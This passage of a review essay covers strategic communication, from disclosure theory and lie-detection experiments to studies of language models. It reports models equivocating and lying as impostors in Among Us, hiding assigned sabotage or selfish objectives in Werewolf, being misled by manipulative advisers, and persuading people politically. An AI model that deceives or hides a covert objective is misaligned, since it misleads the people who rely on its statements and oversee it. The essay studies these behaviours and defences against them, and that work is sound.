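The last model fits best, but its lead is small compared with the standard errors of about 9 on these WAIC scores. It also used each participant's answer from the first task, which the rival models did not. Without that information, the pragmatic model only tied with the minimum acceptable strength model. The difference between 34.7 and 50.1 is better evidence for the pragmatic account, because a theory without motives does not predict it.

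That difference is a correlation, though, because the researchers did not assign people to expect strong or weak evidence. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much effort they made. Everyone also imagined being a contestant before becoming a judge, which may have drawn attention to the contestants' motives. Some of those who expected weaker evidence may have been thinking a step further, since they suggested avoiding the extreme sticks to look less biased. This makes sense if the judge does not know what the speaker wants.

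### When silence is bad news

The judge in the stick contest draws conclusions from sticks that the contestant didn't show. Economists had studied this kind of reasoning since the early 1980s, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom wrote about disclosure. Suppose a used laptop has a quality between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it with a certificate, and buyers pay what they expect the laptop to be worth.

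If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would pay 50. But then every seller whose laptop is worth more than 50 would show one. That would leave uncertified laptops worth between 0 and 50, so buyers would pay only 25 for them. Sellers with laptops worth between 25 and 50 would then show their certificates, and so on until only the worst laptops were left uncertified. Economists call this unravelling. Sellers want to hide bad news, but buyers learn the value of every laptop because they assume that one without a certificate has the lowest possible value.

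Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling fails when listeners don't know whether the speaker has any evidence, because silence then has an innocent explanation. Suppose half of all sellers, whatever the quality of their laptops, have no certificate. Sellers who have one show it only if the quality is above about 41. Buyers pay about 41 when no certificate is shown, because many of these laptops are good and buyers can't tell sellers who are withholding a certificate from those who don't have one.

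It also fails if the speaker can't show everything. If a contestant could reveal all five sticks, a judge could assume that any hidden stick was as short as possible, so the contestant would reveal them all. When the rules allow only one, the judge can conclude only that the others are no longer than the one shown. Milgrom found that a seller who may reveal a limited number of facts reveals the most favourable ones.

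Finally, listeners have to be suspicious enough about what they aren't told. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game where senders could disclose a fact or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many listeners were not suspicious enough, at least when they got no repeated feedback. The senders' expectations of how listeners would react were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld, which suggests they were exploiting the listeners' lack of suspicion.

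Speakers can select what they say in the same way. An investigator funded by a drug company might report that some patients improved and omit that most did not. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) simulated listeners hearing such selective truths. Credulous listeners, who assumed that the speaker wanted to inform them, learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easily misled by persuasive ones. Vigilant listeners, who allowed for possible bias, took longer but worked out the truth more accurately, even when the speaker cared only about persuading them.

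The vigilant listeners succeeded by considering what else the speaker could have said. If most patients had improved, the investigator would have said "most", so "some" suggests a disappointing trial. The pragmatic listener makes the same inference from "some" to "not all" about cookies, although the speaker there has a different motive for choosing the word. The simulations show that a vigilant listener can learn from a biased speaker, but the laboratory game suggests that many people need practice to do so.

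### How commitment can increase or reduce information

The prosecutor can be combined with disclosure theory to show what commitment does. Suppose again that he knows whether each defendant is guilty. If he can prove it but cannot commit to a policy, he shows his proof against the guilty, and the judge treats its absence as a sign of innocence. She convicts 30% and makes no mistakes. If he can prove nothing, she convicts nobody. If he can commit to a policy in advance, he gets 60% in both cases:

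| | Prosecutor cannot commit | Prosecutor commits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Judge cannot check his claims | 0% convicted; judge learns nothing | 60% convicted; judge learns something |
| He can hide facts but not forge them | 30% convicted; judge learns everything | 60% convicted; judge learns something |

Commitment gives the judge more information in the first row and less in the second. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) derives this pattern in a framework that includes cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion as special cases. The pattern also applies to partial commitment, so as the sender's power to commit grows, the amount of information should rise if listeners can't check messages and fall if they can. At full commitment, whether listeners can check should make no difference.

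In their experiment, participants responded to commitment in the directions the theory predicts, but not always by the right amount. Some senders showed what Fréchette and colleagues call commitment blindness. They revealed too much when listeners could check their messages and too little when listeners couldn't, as if they had less power to commit than they did. As a result, rules that made messages checkable increased the information listeners received even where the theory predicts no difference.

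A speaker with the engineer's kind of reward would use commitment to be more informative. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) studies such a speaker, who has many true but imprecise facts about the world and can pass on only one. For instance, a politician may want an investor to be slightly more optimistic about the economy than the facts justify.

A speaker who has many facts and can't commit to a policy for choosing among them sends one close to the most extreme, even if the speaker's bias is small. The listener expects this and corrects for it, so the speaker doesn't shift the listener's action on average. But extreme facts are usually a poor guide to the truth, so both sides lose accuracy. If the speaker can commit, for example because a newspaper has a reputation to protect, the best policy is to send the most informative fact, however large the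 bias. For common bell-shaped distributions, the most informative fact is roughly the most typical one.

An expert with thousands of facts is likely to have some very misleading ones. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore conclude that, where extreme facts are fairly common, a listener can learn more from a poorly informed speaker who shares the listener's preferences than from a well-informed one who doesn't.

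### Language models with a limited budget for checking

In hiring, insurance and second-hand sales, a listener can usually check some claims but not others, and each check costs money. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game called MixTalk to study how language models handle this mixture. The speaker is an applicant, a claimant or a car seller and knows 12 or 24 facts, half of which the listener can check. The speaker wants the listener to be accurate about some facts and to overestimate others. The speaker receives a small penalty for each fact stated and a further penalty if a reliable check exposes a false one. The listener can run only a few checks, is penalised for each, and then estimates all the facts.

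Five models played every role against each other, with 90 games for each pairing. All five have since been superseded. These are the results for the games with 12 facts, where payoffs run from −1 to 1:

| Model | Payoff as speaker | Payoff as listener | Listener's accuracy | Listener's spending on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
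| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better speakers are largely worse listeners, and describe this as a trade-off between offence and defence. The table only partly supports this. Kimi was the best speaker and a poor listener, and Gemini was the reverse, but GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. All five listeners were also about equally accurate. Their payoffs differed mainly because some paid for more checks than others, so the ranking of listeners reflects how many checks they paid for more than how well they resisted persuasion.

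This also explains how the researchers improved Grok as a listener. They told it how often the best listener in each game had used each check, and suggested a limit on spending. In the games with 24 facts, this reduced its spending on checks by about 19% and raised its payoff by about 6%.

Speakers could do reasonably well without saying anything false. GPT-4.1 mini made no false claims in these games. It left out about half of the facts, weighted by their importance to the speaker, and earned only 0.06 less than Kimi, which invented and exaggerated freely. Kimi's approach worked less well in the games with 24 facts, where listeners caught its inventions more often.

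The researchers then changed what the listener could check, with Grok as the speaker and GPT-5 mini as the listener. When claims carried no penalty and the listener could check nothing, Grok invented and exaggerated much more. When the listener automatically learned the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped inventing facts and instead left out unfavourable ones. The listener was most accurate in this version and least accurate when it could check nothing. Reliable checking did not produce the complete unravelling that disclosure theory predicts, in part because there was still a penalty for each stated fact, which gave the speaker an innocent reason to leave things out.

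## Lying to an opponent: from a marble game to Among Us

Contestants in the stick contest can hide sticks but can't invent them. *Strategic behavior in social environments* (Oey, 2023) describes a game, which Oey devised with Adena Schachner and Edward Vul, in which the speaker can report anything and the listener can challenge the report. The listener loses points for a mistaken challenge, so the speaker looks for a lie that would score well but that the listener probably won't challenge.

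### A report that the listener can challenge

Both players see a box of red and blue marbles. The speaker draws ten at random and reports how many are red, truthfully or not. The listener can't see the draw, and either accepts the report or challenges it. In one version, the speaker scores a point for each red marble reported and the listener scores a point for each blue one. If a challenge exposes a lie, the speaker loses 5 points instead and the listener gains 5. A listener who challenges an honest report pays a penalty of 5. These are the scores when the speaker has drawn four red marbles:

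| Report | Listener accepts | Listener challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | speaker 4, listener 6 | speaker 4, listener 1 |
| 7 (false) | speaker 7, listener 3 | speaker −5, listener 5 |

Oey asked players to win by as many points as possible, so only the difference between the two scores matters. An honest report of 4 leaves the speaker 2 points behind if the listener accepts it. A false report of 7 puts the speaker 4 points ahead if the listener accepts it and 10 behind if the listener challenges it. If the listener never challenges a 4, lying gives a better result on average when the chance of a challenge to the 7 is below 43%.

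The listener has a similar calculation to make. Accepting a 7 leaves the listener 4 points behind, catching a lie puts them 10 ahead, and accusing an honest speaker leaves them 9 behind. Challenging is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a lie is above 26%. Accepting a 4 leaves the listener less far behind, so the threshold for challenging it is higher, at 38%.

### How liar and detector reason about each other

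To estimate the probability of a lie, the listener needs to know how speakers lie, and that depends on which reports speakers expect listeners to challenge. Oey's model starts with a listener who challenges half of all reports at random. A speaker who expects this has no reason to tell a small lie, because a report of 10 is no riskier than a report of 6. A listener who expects such a speaker challenges the highest reports, so the next speaker tells more modest lies, and so on.

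At each step, the listener uses Bayes' rule to combine a prediction of the speaker's behaviour with the contents of the box:

P(report r is true) = P(draw r) × P(report r | draw r) / Σ P(draw k) × P(report r | draw k)

The sum covers every number k of red marbles the speaker could have drawn. A speaker draws exactly seven red marbles 20% of the time from a box that is 80% red, but less than 0.1% of the time from one that is 20% red. A false report of seven is therefore much safer with the mostly red box.

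When speaker and listener cooperate, this kind of reasoning converges after enough steps. Between opponents it may instead cycle, as each adjusts to the other's last adjustment. Oey avoids this by using an assumption from economics that each player expects opponents to reason to different depths, with few reasoning very deeply. The player predicts the average behaviour of this mix of opponents and responds by the softmax rule.

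### How people lied about marbles

Oey tested the model on 212 undergraduates, who each played 100 rounds and switched roles every round. They thought they were playing against another person, but their opponent was a computer. After the practice rounds they saw only the total scores, and only every fifth round, so they had little chance to learn which lies worked. The marbles in the box were 20%, 50% or 80% red, and some speakers earned points for red marbles and others for blue.

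Speakers lied more when the draw was bad for them. With a half-red box and points for red, they told the truth 54% of the time after drawing three red marbles and 94% of the time after drawing nine or ten. The table shows how the box and the scoring affected the number of red marbles in speakers' lies, adjusted to a true count of 5, and the number that listeners were least likely to challenge:

| Red marbles in the box | Average lie, speaker scores for red | Average lie, speaker scores for blue | Least challenged report, speaker scores for red | Least challenged report, speaker scores for blue |
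|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

Lies rose with the share of red marbles in the box, which counts against three simpler models of the speaker. In the first, everybody adds a small amount to the truth because larger lies would trouble their conscience. In the second, some people do this and the rest are always honest. The first two models both imply that people lie equally often whatever they draw. In the third, speakers weigh up the points but expect random challenges, so they tell equally extreme lies whatever the box contains.

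With every box, the number listeners trusted most was between 2 and 3 marbles lower when the speaker scored for red than when the speaker scored for blue. So listeners were not merely looking for unlikely numbers either. If they had been, they would have been least suspicious of the most likely draws, 2, 5 and 8.

The six averages should be read with some caution, and the differences between boxes are better evidence than any single average. Three of the six don't favour the speaker at all, such as the 4.8 reported by speakers who had drawn five red marbles and scored for red. Oey counted every false report as a lie, including mistakes, and estimated the averages by fitting straight lines.

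Strategy also explains the size of lies better than how often people tell them. A speaker who draws no red marbles and admits it finishes the round 10 points behind if the listener accepts the report, and a failed lie would leave them equally far behind. Lying therefore risks almost nothing, yet 64% of such speakers told the truth when the box was half red. Oey's full model accounts for this reluctance to lie by subtracting a fixed penalty for lying.

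In the first experiment, both players saw the same box, so speakers might have relied on their own sense of what was plausible. In a second experiment, with 258 students, the speaker saw all 150 marbles and knew that the listener could see only 20 of them through a window. The share of red marbles in the window affected the size of lies far more than the share in the whole box did. It explained about 12% of the variation, compared with 0.3% for the whole box.

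Speakers took the listener's view into account, but they could have done so with a simple rule, such as reporting a number that fits the marbles in the window. Oey concludes that speakers consider listeners' beliefs and listeners consider speakers' goals, but leaves open how much further either reasons. Switching roles every round may also have made players think more about their opponent.

### Lies, deception and damage

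A speaker in the marble game can mislead only by stating a false number. In conversation, a true statement can also mislead, as when a woman is asked whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino and avoids the question by saying that he has mononucleosis. In *Strategic conversation*, Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides discuss a version in which the questioner, Justin, is jealous and doubts that Janet will answer honestly. He still understands her to mean that she hasn't seen Valentino. Grice's theory has trouble explaining this because it derives the implied "no" by assuming that the speaker is cooperative, and Justin doesn't assume that. Asher and Lascarides therefore separate what a message conveys from whether the listener believes it.

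Janet can deny having said no, but a speaker who reports seven marbles can't deny having said seven. This difference has legal consequences. A lawyer asked a witness named Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and Bronston answered that his company had had one for about six months. This was true but falsely suggested that he had never had one himself. A court convicted him of perjury, and the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

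Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines lying and deception separately. Whether a message is a lie depends on its accepted meaning, not on the audience's response. Whether it is deceptive depends on how the audience interprets it, and whether it does damage depends on its consequences. Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, turn these ideas into working definitions. A message is a lie if its literal meaning differs from the truth, and it is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another message that would have left the listener with a more accurate belief.

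According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely accepted definition instead makes a lie a statement that the speaker doesn't believe but wants someone else to believe. The table applies all three definitions to cases from this and earlier sections:

| Case | Lie: literally false | Lie: disbelieved, but meant to be believed | Deceptive: another message would have informed better |
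|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker draws four red marbles, reports 7, and the listener accepts | yes | yes | yes |
| Janet says that Valentino has mononucleosis | no | no | yes |
| Sartre's prisoner invents a hiding place that turns out to be correct | no | yes | no |
| Cooperative guide falsely says "Solid is +2" | yes | yes | yes |
| Adviser with a bias of 0.04 reports 0.40 as 0.44, and the listener subtracts 0.04 | yes | only if the adviser expects to be believed | no |
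| Someone asked where they are going answers "Out" | no | no | yes |

If a lie must be false, the prisoner didn't lie, but only because of a coincidence he knew nothing about. The definition based on belief correctly classifies him as having lied, though applying it requires knowing what he thought. Janet didn't lie under either definition.

The comparative definition of deception correctly includes Janet and excludes the adviser whose exaggeration misleads nobody. Listeners often correct for exaggeration. In another of Oey's experiments, listeners estimated the true number instead of challenging the report, and participants who exaggerated more as speakers also corrected more as listeners. But the definition also includes the person who says "Out" to keep something private, even though this creates no false belief. Requiring that the speaker intend to cause a false belief would exclude this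 case.

The guide's "Solid is +2" gives the tourist a false belief that leads them to a better mushroom, which shows why Sobel treats damage separately. If deception must serve the speaker's own ends, this is not deception, because a cooperative guide has no ends apart from the tourist's.

False signals that everybody expects pose another difficulty. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical predator that copies its prey's mating flashes. Once the prey know that predators and mates flash equally often, a flash gives them no information, so it no longer shifts their beliefs in the wrong direction. The flash can still count as deceptive under the comparative definition, because the prey would have had a more accurate belief if the predator hadn't flashed.

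### Do people prefer evasion to lying?

If people dislike making false statements, they should deceive more readily when they can do so without saying anything false. For example, a manager who knows that the board has rejected an employee's promotion might say only that promotions are on the agenda for the next meeting. Alempaki and colleagues tested this prediction in three online experiments with 3,615 people in Britain.

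A computer selected one of 20 segments on a wheel. The speaker could see the colour of 14 segments, six red and eight blue. The other six were hidden, and five of those were red. The listener guessed the colour from the speaker's message, and earned £2 if correct and £1 if wrong. The speaker earned £2 if the listener guessed red and £1 if the listener guessed blue, so speakers had a reason to deceive only when they saw blue. They could then either tell the truth or use one deceptive option, which differed between groups. One group could tell the direct lie "The segment is RED". The others could send an evasive message that the computer also sent automatically whenever the segment was hidden.

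About half of the speakers deceived. The table compares each evasion with the direct lie, in percentage points adjusted for people's beliefs and backgrounds. In the "revealed" experiment, speakers knew that the listener would later learn whether the segment had been visible.

| Deceptive option | Speakers choosing it, not revealed | Speakers choosing it, revealed | Listeners guessing red |
|---|---|---|---|
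| "I don't know the colour of the segment" | +3.6 (not significant) | −0.7 (not significant) | −23.0 |
| "The segment was more likely to be RED than BLUE" | +13.0 | +10.8 | −12.5 |
| Silence | +12.5 | +1.7 (not significant) | −25.3 |

Speakers chose silence and the partial truth more often than the direct lie, although they didn't expect either to work better. Deniability seems to be part of the appeal, because the preference for silence over the direct lie largely disappeared when the listener would find out. Speakers still chose the partial truth more often than the direct lie in that case.

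Feigned ignorance says nothing about the colour but is still false, and it was not clearly more popular than the direct lie in either experiment. This suggests that speakers were avoiding falsehood as well as exposure. The evidence for this is weaker, because the three evasions differed significantly from each other only after an adjustment for speakers' estimates of how many others would deceive. Speakers gave these estimates after making their own choice, and some may have used them to justify it.

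The direct lie persuaded listeners most easily. Alempaki and colleagues attribute this to listeners who take messages at face value, but Bayes' rule accounts for some of it. After "The segment is RED", a listener should guess red unless more than 75% of speakers lie, because six of the visible segments really are red. After an evasion, the listener should guess red only if no more than 50% of speakers evade, because a hidden segment can also be blue. The partial truth persuaded more people than silence did, although both were equally likely to come from a speaker who didn't know the colour, and this is better evidence that listeners take messages at face value.

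### Impostors in Among Us

Language models have also had to choose between lying and evasion in games where a few players must hide who they are. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, with four to eight players. Most players are crewmates, who win by completing tasks or ejecting every impostor. Impostors secretly kill crewmates and win once there are as many impostors as crewmates. When somebody finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. Llama 3.2, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed, played every role.

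A second language model, Gemini, sorted the players' deceptive statements into types. It classed 91.2% as equivocation, such as an impostor saying they were near a room but didn't really see what happened. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods and 0.7% concealed a relevant fact. The rest were missing or unclassifiable. None of these types predicted who won. The number of impostors and whether the crew's discussions ended in an ejection mattered much more.

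Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training penalises plain falsehoods but not vagueness. Their results are consistent with this but can't test it, because they studied only one model. The 91.2% figure may also be weaker evidence about deception than it appears. About 98% of statements were directives, such as a proposal to check a particular room. Proposals can mislead but can't be false, so players who mostly make them will tell few lies. Equivocation was also the most common category among crewmates, who had no killings to hide. Since none of the published categories is for honest talk, some of what Gemini labelled as deception was probably ordinary vagueness.

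Equivocation increased with the number of ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But longer games allow more ejections and more talk of every kind, which could explain at least part of the link.

### A traitor with a hidden objective

Crewmates at least know what an impostor wants. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) takes this knowledge away from players of Werewolf, a similar game in which six villagers try to identify two werewolves. One villager, the Seer, can learn one player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect one player from attack. In some games, the researchers secretly told one player to care only about surviving, or to help the other side win. They ran 30 games for each combination of role, objective and model, using Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5 mini.

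The villagers won 71% of games when every player pursued their normal objective. A selfish player on their side reduced this by 14 percentage points on average, though few of the individual reductions were statistically clear because there were so few games. Saboteurs did more harm, especially when they played the Seer, whose information other players relied on. In the worst case, the villagers' win rate fell by 57 points.

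A clustering program could largely separate the players' private reasoning by objective, but their public statements overlapped heavily across objectives. Private actions changed too. Qwen's Doctor protected itself 38% of the time when selfish, compared with 6% when loyal. The other players hardly changed their votes, and largely failed to identify the traitor even when the researchers asked whether somebody might have a different objective.

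Public statements gave some clues to a Seer's loyalty. A loyal Seer revealed its role in 36% of its statements, a selfish one in 20% and a saboteur in 22%. The difference shows across many games but is hard to use in a single one, where a Seer that hides its role may just be afraid of attracting the werewolves. Listeners in the marble game had an easier task because they knew which colour the speaker wanted to report and could adjust their suspicion accordingly.

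### When the rules allow deception

Some roles in Among Us and Werewolf require players to deceive, and Diplomacy players expect rivals to lie about their plans. How often players lie in these games is therefore poor evidence of how they would behave where others expect honesty. Permission to lie can change how a model behaves, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo in the mushroom game.

These games also lack many of the usual consequences of lying. Oey points out that students playing for points had no reputation to protect and would not deal again with the person they deceived. The wheel experiments are closer to everyday temptation because the instructions did not assign speakers a deceptive role and honesty cost them money. But speakers still had only one chance to deceive, and the listener was a stranger.

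Games that allow deception are more informative about what speakers can do and what listeners can detect. If a model can hide its objective from players who already suspect each other, colleagues who trust it are unlikely to detect that objective from its statements alone. They might still detect it by checking the model's actions, which the players in Werewolf often couldn't see.

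## A recommendation with a referral bonus: how listeners discount motives

The villagers in Werewolf couldn't tell what a traitor wanted. A customer often knows what a speaker wants. If a friend recommends a credit card and mentions a referral bonus, the customer knows what the friend stands to gain, and has to judge how much the friend also cares about the customer. The vigilance model of Oktar and colleagues, which introduced λ as the speaker's weight on the listener, treats this as an inference about three unknowns at once: what the card is worth to the listener, what the speaker earns if the listener gets it, and λ. After a message, the probability of each combination of the three is proportional to

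P(message | listener's reward, speaker's reward, λ) × P(listener's reward) × P(speaker's reward) × P(λ)

The listener then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the card is good.

### One card and three unknowns

Suppose the card is equally likely to be good or bad for the customer. A good card is worth 1 more to the customer than keeping an old card, and a bad card is worth 1 less. The friend earns a bonus B if the customer signs up, so a sign-up is worth λ + (1 − λ)B to the friend if the card is good and −λ + (1 − λ)B if it is bad. The friend expects the customer to follow the advice and uses the softmax rule with precision 3 to choose between recommending the card and advising against it.

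With λ = 0.5 and a bonus of 1, a sign-up is worth 1 to the friend if the card is good and 0 if it is bad. The friend then recommends a good card 95% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, so a customer who hears a recommendation should believe that the card is good with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.50), or 66%. The table gives this belief for other values:

| λ | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 3 |
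|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 54% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 66% | 51% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 84% | 66% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The same praise is convincing in the bottom row and conveys nothing in the top one. In the rows between, a larger bonus makes the praise less convincing, even though the bonus is unrelated to the card's quality. Psychologists call this explaining away. For example, water on a window suggests rain, but less strongly once you notice that the sprinkler is on.

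Suppose the customer does not know λ but thinks it is equally likely to be 0.75 or 0, and the bonus is 3. A recommendation raises the probability that the card is good to only 57%, and lowers the probability that the friend cares from 50% to 43%. If the friend instead advises against the card, the customer can be 98% sure that it is bad and almost certain that the friend cares, because a selfish friend would hardly ever give up the bonus. The customer can also make inferences about a bonus that nobody has mentioned. If λ is 0.5 and the bonus is equally likely to be 0 or 3, a recommendation raises the probability of a bonus from 50% to 66%.

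### How people judged the card

Oktar and colleagues tested the model on 77 American adults. Each participant imagined that someone who had done a lot of research recommended the "DoubleCash" card and sent a sign-up link. Participants rated the card from 1 (much worse than others) to 7 (much better), then rated it again after learning that the recommender would get nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. They did this for recommendations from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend and a romantic partner.

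Participants trusted the closer characters more, and larger bonuses made them more sceptical. In a regression, the coefficient for the bonus was −0.23, and the interaction between the bonus and the recommender's altruism was +0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.09. So a bonus lowered trust less when the recommender was someone close, as in the table, but with 77 people the evidence for this was modest.

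Praise from strangers with large bonuses pushed ratings below the neutral midpoint. The model does not predict this; no entry in the table is below 50%. Participants may have assumed that a card company which pays $1,000 for a referral expects to get the money back from the customer, so the recommender would gain at their expense.

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reported two larger experiments in 2025. The first had 626 participants and added an estate agent who recommends a house and a doctor who recommends a medicine. The interaction was now clear. Across the 16 combinations of speaker and incentive, the average answers correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.99.

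However, a much simpler rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence, did just as well. It has no parameters to fit, while the rational model has three. Each explained about 32% of the variation in individual answers, and the simple rule scored slightly better on a measure that penalises extra parameters. The rational model was better only at predicting how much less a bonus matters when it goes to someone benevolent.

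The second experiment, with 555 participants, was designed to separate the two. The speaker and the listener now gained together. They split the card's referral bonus equally, for example, or the drug company paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. The simple rule still predicts that a larger incentive lowers trust. The rational model predicts the opposite, and this is what happened. The table gives the correlations between average answers and predictions:

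| Scenario | Separate rewards, rational model | Shared rewards, rational model | Shared rewards, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.59 |
| House | 0.94 | 0.96 | −0.21 |
| Medicine | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.49 |

To handle shared rewards, the model adds a number ρ for how closely the speaker's and listener's rewards move together. If the speaker gains the maximum, the listener's starting probability of gaining is 0.5 × (1 − ρ) + ρ, which is 90% when ρ = 0.8. A large bonus therefore raises this probability when ρ is positive, though a selfish speaker's praise still adds nothing to it. A negative ρ would explain why listeners are suspicious of strangers with large bonuses.

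A rule that adds the incentive instead of subtracting it would also have done well in the second experiment, so people may switch between simple rules according to the situation. They would still need to recognise which situation they were in. The researchers helped them by explaining that the rewards were shared, and excluded 83 people who didn't understand this. In both experiments, participants also had no money at stake and knew the exact bonus, whereas real salespeople seldom disclose their commission.

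### Language models reading sales pitches

People increasingly ask language models to read such pitches for them. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the card, house and medicine scenarios to ten language models, all since superseded. They asked each one to rate how trustworthy each speaker was, how attractive each incentive was and how good the recommended option was. They then put the trustworthiness and incentive ratings into the rational model and compared the result with the language model's own rating of the option.

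Average correlations ranged from 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.91 for GPT-4o, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B in between. The reasoning models did worse, at about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it.

Wu and colleagues then took the sponsored segments from 300 randomly chosen YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three of the models the same questions about the channel, the sponsorship deal and the product. The correlations almost disappeared. They recovered somewhat when the researchers added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The ranges in the table cover four ways of asking:

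| Model | Simple scenarios (average) | YouTube, original prompt | YouTube, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The added sentence produced a statistically significant improvement in eight of the twelve comparisons. With it, the models were more consistent on the shortest quarter of the transcripts than on the longest, which suggests that other details distracted them from the speaker's motives.

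These low correlations mean that a model's rating of a product had little to do with its own ratings of the channel's trustworthiness and incentives, not that the models believed the adverts. Some of the fall may come from the sample. Every channel had a paid sponsor, so the incentives probably varied less than they did with bonuses between $0 and $1,000, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation.

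### Agents that take bad advice

A model that acts on a pitch can do more damage than one that only rates it. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 24 tasks built around real hazards. Each tested model had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5, which had the right answer, sent it suggestions, with instructions to help in some runs and to mislead in others.

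Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Good advice raised this to 91% and bad advice lowered it to about 31%. Yet the agents could tell good advice from bad. When asked to rate the suggested action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they gave bad suggestions an average of −0.47 and good ones 0.54. They seem to have trusted the adviser and evaluated its advice only when asked.

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a warning in the prompt that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative. The other was a program called a vigilance harness, which queries the model three separate times so that the adviser's arguments can't influence the agent's own plan. The first query extracts the action that the adviser suggests, the second rates that action without seeing the advice, and the third chooses an action independently. The program uses the rating to update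 a running estimate of how useful the adviser is, and follows the adviser over the agent's own plan only if this estimate exceeds the agent's usual success rate.

These are the approximate success rates, worked out from the average changes that Robinson and colleagues report:

| | Misleading adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 71% | 71% |
| Advice without protection | 31% | 91% |
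| Advice with a warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Advice with the vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness removes almost all the harm from bad advice but also most of the benefit of good advice, so an agent that ignored every suggestion would do about as well. This happens because the estimate of the adviser's usefulness starts at 0.5, and a first suggestion with a positive rating v raises it only to 0.5 + v²/4. An agent that succeeds 71% of the time alone will therefore follow a first suggestion that conflicts with its own plan only if it rates that suggestion above 0.92. The harness may be more useful where the agent is weak or the adviser has had time to earn trust.

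Becoming harder to persuade is thus different from becoming better at telling good advice from bad. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measure the two separately with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. They challenge a model's answers both when the user is right and when the user is wrong, and record how often it gives in:

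discrimination = z(share of correct challenges accepted) − z(share of wrong challenges accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that accepts 84% of correct challenges and 50% of wrong ones has a discrimination of about 1, and so does a model that accepts 50% of correct challenges and 16% of wrong ones. The second model looks more resistant to manipulation, but it accepts fewer challenges of both kinds and is no better at telling them apart.

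Basta and colleagues tested seven models, and only the two from the GPT-6 family discriminated well. When the user cited a source that the model couldn't look up, five models gave in more readily and four became worse at discriminating. The researchers also told the models to change an answer only if re-checking it or verifiable evidence supported the change. This instruction mostly affected how readily the models gave in, and it improved discrimination in only one.

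Some models fail to discount a source even when they are told exactly how unreliable it is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two reasoning models four-option multiple-choice questions, each with a prediction from a source of stated reliability. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, and one that is right 0% of the time rules out the option it names. Both models still moved towards the named option in both cases.

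### How far AI can shift political opinions

A language model can also be a speaker with a motive, if a campaign or company gives it one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade almost 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. Conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinions by 15.9 points.

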